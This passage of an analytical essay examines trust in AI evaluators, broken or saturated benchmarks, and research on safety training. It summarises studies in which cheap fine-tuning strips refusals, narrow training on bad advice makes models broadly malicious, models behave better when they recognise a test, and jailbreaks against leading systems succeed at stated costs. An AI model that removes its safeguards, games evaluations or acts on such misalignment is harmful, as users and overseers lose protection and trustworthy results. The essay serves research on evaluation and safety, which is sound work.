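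Bad news lowered trust more than good news raised it. Slovic originally reported only how many people chose the most extreme answers, but *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) describes a re-analysis that uses all the ratings. On a scale from −7 to +7, the average bad item lowered trust by 4.73 points and the average good item raised it by 3.07, so bad news had about one and a half times the effect. Falsified records and drunk employees did the most damage, much more than an accident at a plant in another state.

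Slovic argued that trust is easier to lose than to gain partly because bad news is easier to notice. An accident or a lie is a definite event, but it is unclear how many good events make up a day of safe operation. Evaluators have the same difficulty, because the press covers a benchmark's broken tasks but not another month of ranking models correctly.

Distrust can also prevent people from finding out that they are wrong. Eiser and White cite research suggesting that people with low trust tend to avoid others, so they have fewer chances to learn anything good about them. A ministry that stops reading an institute's reports won't notice if they improve.

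### When bad news does not weigh more

Nuclear power was unpopular with many of the people Slovic surveyed. They may have given more weight to bad news because it was bad, or because it agreed with what they already thought.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tried to separate these explanations by surveying 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good news overall, but most people with clear opinions interpreted the news to fit those opinions. Among people with intermediate views, bad news still had more effect. Many officials and members of the public probably have no firm opinion of AI evaluators. If they react like the respondents with intermediate views, an evaluator's mistakes will influence them more than its successes.

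*New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) describes two surveys about the nuclear and food industries. People who distrusted an industry at the start trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news. An evaluator that has lost its audience's trust may therefore gain less from a good report than an evaluator that never lost it.

Eiser and White then showed that the asymmetry can reverse. They gave people the same 12 events, six good and six bad, set in either the nuclear industry or the drug industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news had more effect than good news in the nuclear version, but less in the drug version. They found a similar reversal with food additives, where good news about vitamins tended to outweigh bad news.

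They also had evidence from the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Eiser and two colleagues had surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the accident, and they surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still strongly predicted their later ones. The survey measured attitudes to nuclear power rather than trust in its managers, but it suggests that even a very serious accident need not destroy established support.

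A 2025 dispute shows how prior beliefs may affect how people react to AI evaluations. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes the reaction to a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which said that many tests of whether models secretly misbehave relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, took this as proof that the tests were designed to "grab headlines". Researchers who ran such tests replied that extreme scenarios help identify real dangers, even if they don't show how a model will normally behave. Both sides accepted that the scenarios were artificial but disagreed about their value.

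Such criticism can harm evaluators who had no part in the disputed work. In one of Eiser and White's experiments, people lost much of their trust in a doctor who wrongly judged a situation to be safe, and their trust in doctors in general also fell, though by less.

### Honest mistakes and concealed ones

The effect of a mistake also depends on its type and on whether the person responsible admits it. Eiser and White asked people about managers of a nuclear plant who had correctly detected a danger, missed one, raised a false alarm or correctly concluded that there was no danger. In half of the cases, the managers told the public what had happened.

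Trust fell by far the most when managers missed a danger and concealed it. It fell much less when they admitted that they had ignored signs of corrosion in a tank that later leaked. False alarms raised trust if managers were open about them, and raised it more than openly reporting a real danger did.

These results suggest that evaluators lose less trust when they publish their own errors than when someone else finds them. In March 2026 METR corrected its estimates of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. If people judge evaluators as they judged the plant managers, the correction should have reduced trust in METR much less than an outsider's discovery of the same error would have.

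But the findings could also encourage evaluators to exaggerate danger, since a false alarm seems to do them no harm. Eiser and White warn that people who tolerate one false alarm may not tolerate several in a row, and their experiments tested only single events.

### The weight of an event and the time to recover

None of these studies measured how long trust takes to return. Slovic's respondents rated imaginary news once, and the Chernobyl survey shows how far attitudes moved but not whether they moved back. How slowly trust recovers depends on how often good news reaches people, as well as on how strongly they react to bad news.

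If the ratings in Slovic's survey could be added together, an average bad item would lower trust in an evaluator by 4.73 points and each good item would restore 3.07, so two good items would more than repair the damage. If a well-received report reached its audience every three months, the evaluator would recover in six months. If one reached its audience only every two years, recovery would take four years, and it would still take two years if good and bad news had equal weight.

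Infrequent evidence can therefore make recovery slow even without psychological asymmetry. In practice, the effects of separate reports probably don't simply add together. People may pay less attention to a second good report than to the first, or ignore good reports altogether until they trust the evaluator again. In that case, how quickly trust returns depends on how much remains, just as the training of new reviewers depends on how many experienced ones are left.

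A study of how trust recovers would have to question the same officials, developers and members of the public several times before and after a real error. It should also record what they do, because people may say they distrust an evaluator but still rely on its results for lack of anything better.

### SWE-bench: a replacement that also failed

Errors in a benchmark reduce its credibility because its scores don't mean what people thought. A benchmark can also become saturated when the best models score so highly that it can't distinguish between them. A saturated benchmark's results may still be correct, but in both cases users need a new test.

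SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix real software bugs. The model receives a program and a description of the bug, and its fix counts as correct if the program then passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI released this set of 500 problems in 2024 after human programmers had screened them. Many developers then used it to compare their models.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped recommending the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. That is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests lower a model's score and familiar problems raise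 it, so scores were hard to interpret.

The faulty tests had been in the benchmark since its release, so people had relied on it for about 18 months before its credibility fell in February. OpenAI had an interest in the matter because it competes on these scores, but Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, independently rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

OpenAI immediately recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, in its place. About five months later, in July, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too, because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A company can switch benchmarks in a day, but checking hundreds of programming problems takes much longer, and OpenAI seems to have discovered the extent of the faults only after recommending the replacement.

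### METR's tasks: too short for the newest models

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half of the time, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1*, a new version of the measure that METR published in January 2026, reached its limit in just over three months. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

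The tasks still measured weaker models accurately, and METR itself announced the limit. But a government could no longer use this test to learn how much further the newest models had advanced.

Longer tasks are slow to produce because METR needs to know how long skilled people take to complete them. Having three people attempt each of 50 new 40-hour tasks would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. METR could hire many people at once, but it would still have to design the tasks and check them for faults.

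Models also improve while this work goes on. METR estimated in January that the time horizon had doubled roughly every three months since 2024. At that rate, a new set of tasks that could measure horizons up to four times the best model's would be outgrown in about six months. This is another case of growing demand, because a replacement no harder than the old test would achieve little.

### FrontierMath: corrected, then saturated

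Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. On 12 June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath, which addressed errors in 42% of its problems. The corrected Tier 4 had 43 problems.

Less than three months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected tier. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the model then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated in September.

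Epoch's correction made the benchmark more accurate, but couldn't keep it useful for long. The scores behind the apparent jump from 5% to 97.6% come from different sets of problems, and models could have lost marks for correct answers because of errors in the original set. The corrections alone can't explain a rise this large, but its exact size is uncertain.

| Benchmark | What happened | When | Replacement |
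|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Faulty tests and problems already seen in training | February 2026 | SWE-bench Pro, recommended immediately |
| SWE-bench Pro | About 30% of tasks broken, by OpenAI's estimate | July 2026 | No clear successor |
| METR's time horizon tasks | Too short for the newest models | May 2026 | No clear successor; METR used a broader index in November |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original | Errors in problems | Corrected June 2026 | Corrected version, 12 June |
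| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | Saturated | September 2026 | No clear successor |

As of December 2026, none of the three benchmarks seems to have a successor that people use and trust as widely, but evaluators have other ways to measure progress. When METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn, it used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The index depends less on any one test, but it may still mislead if several of its benchmarks have errors or are saturated at the same time.

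The table shows when benchmarks failed and when organizations offered replacements, but not how much people's trust fell or whether it recovered. A developer may have accepted the corrected FrontierMath the day it appeared, or may have begun to doubt every benchmark Epoch publishes.

### The dispute over evaluators' independence

An evaluator can use sound tests and still lose credibility if people think it is too close to the companies it assesses. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions in consulting fees from it. When signs of fraud appeared, the firm overlooked them to avoid upsetting its client. Koivula and Tlaie argue that AI evaluators face a similar risk because many are small enough to depend on a single company's contracts.

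The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, has tried to set common rules with AEF-1, a standard that lists minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. The developer must not control the evaluator's organization or finances. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest and state whether anyone working on the evaluation is also employed by the developer or a direct competitor. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that several organizations have adopted the standard voluntarily.

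In its completed AEF-1 form, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to evaluate Astra before release. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and got only four. Readers of the form know to treat the results with caution, but the standard did not give SecureBio more time.

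Evaluators have little power to negotiate better terms. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that companies have all the bargaining power and that only a legal requirement for outside evaluations would change this.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 makes evaluations look more independent than they are. He points out that its employment question covers only current employees of a developer. An evaluator who left the company last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about earlier ties as well. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, for example, considers interests from the previous 48 months relevant.

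He gives examples from published evaluations. METR's team for an assessment of Anthropic included someone who was discussing a job with the company, but the form correctly recorded that nobody on the team worked there. Another person joined METR soon after leaving OpenAI and contributed to a report evaluating OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his earlier job.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 forbids the company under evaluation from controlling its evaluator but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. In November OpenAI announced that the AI company Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors, who work inside a developer with unusually wide access. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't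 show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

His objection about future access is the hardest to answer. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may fear that the company won't invite it back, and no disclosure form can remove that fear. METR seems to recognize the problem. It does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. NPR quotes METR acknowledging that these benefits encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

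### How strong is the criticism?

Bak-Coleman's examples show ties between evaluators and developers, but not that anyone changed a result because of those ties. Outsiders can rarely tell what an evaluator would have written without a conflict of interest, which is why journals ask for disclosure without waiting for proof of bias.

The closest thing to a reply from the Forum came before this criticism, when people involved in the project responded to Bak-Coleman's earlier post about Forum members' ties to the AI industry by referring him to AEF-1. He then responded with his list of gaps. One could also defend the standard on practical grounds. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom campaigns for independent verification of AI, told NPR that only a few dozen organizations worldwide do this work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, said that anyone with enough expertise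 has probably worked with people at the companies.

This is a good argument against banning everyone with a past tie, because a ban could leave too few people able to do the work. But it is not a reason to exempt evaluators from disclosing recent jobs or current job talks. Disclosure would take little effort, and METR already discloses some ties. It has said that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, and Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures. The Forum could collect this information by adding a few questions to its form.

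Consultancies can have conflicts of interest too. In September Anthropic announced that Accenture would provide Anthropic's first embedded evaluators. According to NPR, Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to encourage businesses to use Anthropic's AI tools, and the announcement did not mention the potential conflict.

### Trusting evidence that others can't see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators had access to private data and could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, so readers couldn't check it. METR disclosed the removal and described the kinds of evidence that were missing.

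Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. This may be true, but readers can't check it either.

Many people relied on the assessment anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it had led many to expect rapid AI progress sooner. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's credibility had evidently survived the discovery that its time horizon tasks were too short for the newest models. However, Mowshowitz and many other readers already believed that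 progress was accelerating, so their reaction may reflect those beliefs more than METR's reputation.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have had little reason to publish this. Still, a disagreement about a past warning sign probably harms a company less than a finding that it must stop using a model, so the review is weaker evidence of how METR would act under greater pressure.

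### Can rules work faster than a record?

Some of the survey evidence suggests that policies can earn trust faster than the history of honest dealings that Dierickx and Cool described. In the re-analysis of Slovic's data, Eiser and White compared news about general policies, such as careful selection and training of employees, with news about single events. Good policies raised trust by 3.64 points on average, and good events raised it by 2.50.

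A second study, designed for this comparison, produced a similar result. On a smaller scale, good policies raised trust by 1.69 points and bad policies lowered it by 1.68, while good events raised it by 0.83. Eiser and White suggest that people give more weight to policies because a policy affects many future decisions, whereas an event may be an exception.

A good record seems to have built less trust than some forms of oversight. In a chart of Slovic's 26 good news items, five years without problems ranks about halfway down, below a government inspector at the plant and public access to its records. The most effective item was a local board with authority to close the plant.

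These results are encouraging for a standard like AEF-1, since an evaluator can adopt it in a day, while building a track record would take years. But respondents read about policies that were already in operation, and had no reason to doubt that managers followed them. Readers of an AEF-1 form have to judge whether the rules are strict enough and whether the evaluator has followed them. If critics find gaps, publishing the rules could even reduce trust. AEF-1 also gives evaluators no authority to stop a release, and authority of that kind made the local board so effective.

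Rules about evaluators' independence don't guarantee that their tests are sound. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply outside the settings in which evaluators tested a model. Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Even a completely independent evaluator with unlimited time could be wrong for either reason, and only comparing its results with later events would reveal the error.

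Comparing an evaluator's judgments with what later happens is slow and often inconclusive. If an evaluator warns that a model is dangerous and the developer fixes it, nobody sees the harm that the warning prevented. The evaluator may have been right or just lucky if nothing goes wrong with a model it called safe.

Evaluators could build a track record faster by making more claims that outsiders can check soon. They could predict how a model will score on a new test, or ask another organization to reproduce a random sample of their results. Benchmark makers could have outsiders check a sample of their tasks before release and publish the error rate. An audit like OpenAI's could then have happened before developers spent 18 months competing on SWE-bench Verified. Rules that required these practices might rebuild credibility faster, mainly by making evaluators' successes and failures visible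 sooner.

METR's disagreement with Anthropic may provide an early example. McCandlish said in November that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy. If the company concludes that it has crossed the threshold, METR's judgement will look sound. If it disagrees with METR, outsiders will struggle to tell who is right while most of the important evidence remains secret.

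## Safety training that is quickly undone and sometimes quickly repaired

An evaluator may need years to build a record, but anyone who can train a model further can change its behaviour with one short training run. Robustness can therefore fall quickly, and some experiments suggest it can recover just as quickly. However, a model that behaves well again on the usual tests may still fail the next time somebody retrains or attacks it.

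### How a model learns to refuse

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. It picks up facts and writing styles, including those of swindlers and villains. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good replies and adjust it towards the replies that people prefer. Afterwards, the model usually refuses to explain how to make a weapon, though it may still have the relevant knowledge from pretraining.

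Customers can often train the finished model further on examples of their own, a step known as fine-tuning. As Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe it, fine-tuning looks for a change Δθ to the model's parameters θ that minimizes

−Σ log p(reply | instructions, question; θ + Δθ)

Here p is the probability that the model gives the reply in the customer's example, and the sum covers all of the customer's examples and no other questions. So the total doesn't get worse if the change also makes the model more willing to answer dangerous requests.

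Qi and colleagues tested how much fine-tuning could reduce the safety of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that the companies' own policies prohibited, and another model scored the answers. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made it follow nearly any harmful instruction, even though developers had used thousands or even millions of examples for safety training. Ten other examples, none openly harmful, also removed most refusals, so a developer can't rely on screening customers' data for harmful content.

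Customers can also weaken a model by accident. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless public question-and-answer datasets also made both models less safe, though to a lesser extent. A school that fine-tunes a chatbot to teach history might not think to check whether it still refuses dangerous requests.

Both models are now old, but the weakness persists in newer ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that basic techniques can still cheaply remove refusals from models whose parameters anyone can download.

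### Why a little training can undo so much

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Once a reply opens with an apology, the rest of the refusal tends to follow, so safety training can succeed without much changing what the model would write after a different opening. Qi and other colleagues develop this explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). If they are right, fine-tuning can remove a refusal by changing the probabilities of the first few tokens. They propose limiting how far later fine-tuning can change those probabilities.

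A different method of safety training may affect later parts of the reply more strongly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard method with one that presents the training examples in stages. The researchers measured how strongly each discouraged the tokens of 200 unsafe replies. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average effect across three models was 2.7 times as large with the staged method. The shallowness therefore seems to come partly from how developers train models. But the result doesn't by itself show that the deeper training would survive fine-tuning.

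Another explanation is that pretraining uses vastly more text than safety training, so it affects the model much more strongly. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji and colleagues argue that this makes models "elastic", meaning that they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. To test this, the researchers saved copies of a model at successive stages of training, then trained the earlier copy on data from the later stage and the later copy on data from the earlier stage. Training the later copy on earlier data gave a closer fit in every model and dataset they tried. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two directions used different data and some text is easier to fit.

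According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Ji and colleagues also found that models with more safety training behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on bad examples. This resembles Coronado's sink, in which the water level changes fastest when it is furthest from its resting point. If the finding holds generally, developers can't make a model robust just by adding more of the same safety training.

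The two explanations are compatible, since a small amount of training may be enough to change only the opening of a reply. But they suggest different remedies. Developers should change their training methods if safety training is shallow, and may also need to change what goes into pretraining if pretraining pulls the model back.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

A model without refusals is dangerous mainly when somebody asks it for something harmful. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a different problem when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not to mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

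In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated and extended the experiment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and then asked them 44 unrelated questions. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

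Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers in the training data were wrong, but for code it took three quarters.

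The effect can be large in fairly small models. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers remained coherent.

Emergent misalignment involves more than a loss of refusals. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the normal version. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that their misaligned model answered harmless questions badly but did not clearly become more likely to answer harmful ones.

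Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns many characters, or "personas", from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice and who also behave badly in other ways. The researchers searched GPT-4o's internal activity for patterns that had grown stronger during fine-tuning, and found one that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening this pattern in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced misalignment.

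Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four models with published parameters. Strengthening a single pattern produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text related to these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that fine-tuning revives something the model learned in pretraining.

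Some models are more vulnerable than others. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Its evidence suggests that smaller models may lack the capacity for the effect, but Turner and colleagues and Rao and colleagues both produced it in 14-billion-parameter models. Rao and colleagues chose the dataset that had caused the most misalignment in earlier work, so the type of data probably matters as well as model size.

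Developers can often avoid broad misalignment by stopping training sooner. In most of the cases that *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* examines, models learned the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned, and stopping early preserved more than 90% of their performance on that task. Models stopped early may still perform slightly worse on it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong case in which a model fitted the narrow data equally well and was better aligned overall.

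### A repair that needed fewer than 150 examples

Wang and colleagues also tried to reverse the damage by taking the GPT-4o model they had fine-tuned on 6,000 pieces of insecure code and training it on secure code. After 35 training steps of four examples each, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps lowered the score to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

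This is strong evidence against the idea that safe behaviour must take longer to restore than to lose. The repair used less than a fortieth as many examples as the damage did. That ratio probably exaggerates the difference, because the model may have become misaligned well before the last of the 6,000 examples. But even if 600 had been enough to misalign it, the repair would still have used fewer.

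*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a similar result in three smaller models, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Researchers used one type of data to make the models misaligned, then trained them on good examples of the same type or another. Misalignment was low after most of these repairs, whether or not the types matched.

Fast repair may be consistent with the claim that models return to their earlier training. A few thousand bad examples are a tiny part of GPT-4o's training, which includes its post-training as a helpful assistant. If models tend to return to whatever they were trained on most, a little good training might be enough to restore the assistant's behaviour.

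These experiments repaired emergent misalignment caused by narrow training on bad answers. They don't show that a few harmless examples would restore refusals that somebody had deliberately removed. Wang and colleagues warn that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misaligned behaviour.

### Good behaviour or resistance?

A low misalignment score after a repair shows only how the model behaves on one set of questions before anyone disturbs it again, so it doesn't measure robustness. Similarly, a chart of weekly output shows what a depleted team produces but not how many reviewers it has left.

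Wang and colleagues found that recovery was sometimes incomplete even when they did not disturb the model. On a broader set of questions, every kind of bad behaviour declined, but some kinds had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model they had repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Training in another subject seems to have suppressed the broad misbehaviour without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code that led to it.

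Researchers can also find hidden problems by making their questions resemble the original bad training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. After 10,000 conversations, almost all of its answers to the standard questions were acceptable. When the instructions resembled a coding task, 0.41% of its answers (roughly ten in 2,400) were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

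The repair had clearly removed most of the problem, but Dubiński and colleagues found much higher rates of misaligned answers when they mixed good and bad examples from the start. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions but 22.3% of the time with coding instructions. The newer GPT-4.1 reached 31.2% with the same instructions. A developer who overlooks some bad examples in a large, mostly good dataset could therefore get a clean test result for a badly misaligned model.

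Rao and colleagues tested more directly whether repairing a model protects it from being misaligned again. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, and then on risky advice again. At first, the repair seemed fast and lasting. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the model stayed aligned during the second round of risky advice.

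They then noticed that the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and the repaired model could become misaligned again. The earlier protection had apparently depended on this superficial difference. The experiment shows how a developer could mistake the effect of a quirk in the data for lasting safety, but it used only one main model and an eight-question test, so it can't overturn the evidence from GPT-4o.

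A defence built into the fine-tuning process may not last either. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) presents a method that suppresses some of the internal patterns linked to misalignment while a model learns a new task. The method worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned when training continued.

A better test of recovery would be to give a repaired model and an untouched copy of the original the same bad training, and count how many examples each takes to fail. If the repaired model failed sooner, this would be a case of hysteresis, because the repair would have restored its behaviour but not its resistance. If both failed after the same number, the repair would have restored the original's resistance, but that resistance might have been weak to begin with. For example, a developer who reloaded a saved copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo would get back a model whose safety training ten examples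 could undo.

### Defences that improved within months

Besides training the model itself, developers can add filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, and they can improve these filters after each new attack. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works against jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

Peng and colleagues took one successful example of each of six types of jailbreak, had an AI model write about 1,000 similar examples of each type, and used these to train a filter. Averaged over three models, the success rate of the same types of attack fell by 99.6%. It fell by 93.6% for variants that the filter had not seen, which the researchers designed to imitate attackers adapting to the defence. After this training, the filter blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before.

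This kind of repair can't begin until somebody notices an attack, and Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognize successful attacks afterwards. If a developer reviews a random 1% of conversations, a jailbreak used 350 times has a 97% chance of appearing in the sample at least once (1 − 0.99^350), but one used a single time has a 1% chance. Rapid response is therefore more useful against attacks that spread than against one person who needs a single dangerous answer.

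Real systems have also become harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading systems released six months apart and measured how long its experts took to find a jailbreak that worked across a range of requests about biological weapons and similar misuse. They needed ten minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. Several companies added new safety training and monitoring in this period.

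The comparison shows that developers can build much stronger defences within months if they invest in them, though it doesn't show one model recovering from a loss, because these were two different systems. The progress was not just a by-product of better models, since the institute found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), written by the leader of the institute's attack team, also attributes the gains to effort and investment.

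The gains are narrow, however. Davies said that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute has also found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. In February 2026 it announced an automated attack that worked against the best-defended systems, so defences that now take experts many hours to break may take much less effort in future.

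Differences between companies are even larger. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests that FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, ran on four leading models in July. Its testers tried 1,500 combinations of publicly known techniques against each model. They estimated that finding a jailbreak that worked on most requests in a dangerous subject cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no such jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so they put the cost for those models above $14,200.

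FAR.AI's results suggest that the weaker models' developers could improve quickly by adopting defences that competitors already use. Until they do, an attacker who fails with one model can switch to another. FAR.AI tested only known techniques, so the two stronger models may still be vulnerable to more skilled attackers.

### Hosted models and published weights

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can repair it for everyone at once. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, describes how the UK institute took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute shares such findings with companies, which try to fix the problem and report back. A developer can also ban a user, stop offering fine-tuning or withdraw the model. The developer's control is incomplete while customers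 can fine-tune the model, as Qi and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

None of this works once a developer publishes a model's parameters, or weights. Users can run their own copies without the developer's filters and remove the refusals. The developer can release a safer version but can't repair or delete copies people have already downloaded. Davies estimates that models with published weights are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

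Developers who plan to publish weights therefore need protection that doesn't depend on later repairs. The UK AI Security Institute points to early evidence that removing some harmful material from the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones. Users can't recover knowledge the model never acquired, though someone with the right data might be able to teach it to the model. The institute says it is still unclear how precisely this method works in practice.

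Published models also limit how long the safeguards on hosted models can keep a dangerous capability out of reach. The institute cites estimates that the best published models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If a hosted model can find serious security holes in widely used software, for example, software companies may have only that long to fix them before a model without safeguards can find them too.

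## What formal models say about recovery time

Few of the cases so far have a full record of both loss and recovery, so researchers have also used mathematical models to study recovery. These models can't predict how long a real team will take to recover, but they can show the conditions under which recovery would be slow or impossible. In one of two papers from September 2026, an organization that has let its reviewers' skills decline can always rebuild them, while in the other it may lose them permanently.

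### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, by Li Gan and Eric Gan, describes an organization whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. In each period, the organization decides how much to invest in its staff's skill, by paying for training or by leaving them some work to check by hand. It tries to minimize the combined cost of this investment and the errors it misses.

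Gan and Gan treat checking as a matter of evidence, which comes from three sources:

total evidence = baseline + human skill + checker

The baseline is what people notice without special training. The probability of catching an error is

Φ(√(total evidence) − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The number 1.645 holds false alarms at 5%. Without some such limit, staff could catch every error by rejecting everything.

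Extra evidence raises detection less when there is already a lot of it. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the baseline is 0.25 units of evidence, the weakest checker adds 2.25 and the best adds 16. Suppose the staff have one unit of skill and gain another. The formula gives a rise in detection from 30% to 44% with no checker, and from 59% to 68% with the weakest one. With the best checker, detection is already 99.4% and rises by less than 0.2 percentage points.

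An organization with the best checker therefore gains almost nothing from extra skill while the checker is working. The skill would help during an interruption, but a working checker has only a 3% chance of being down in the next period, so the organization invests less in skill. The table shows what happens when each checker fails after working for a long time.

| Checker | Skill kept | Detection while it works | When it first fails | After 1 period | After 5 | After 10 |
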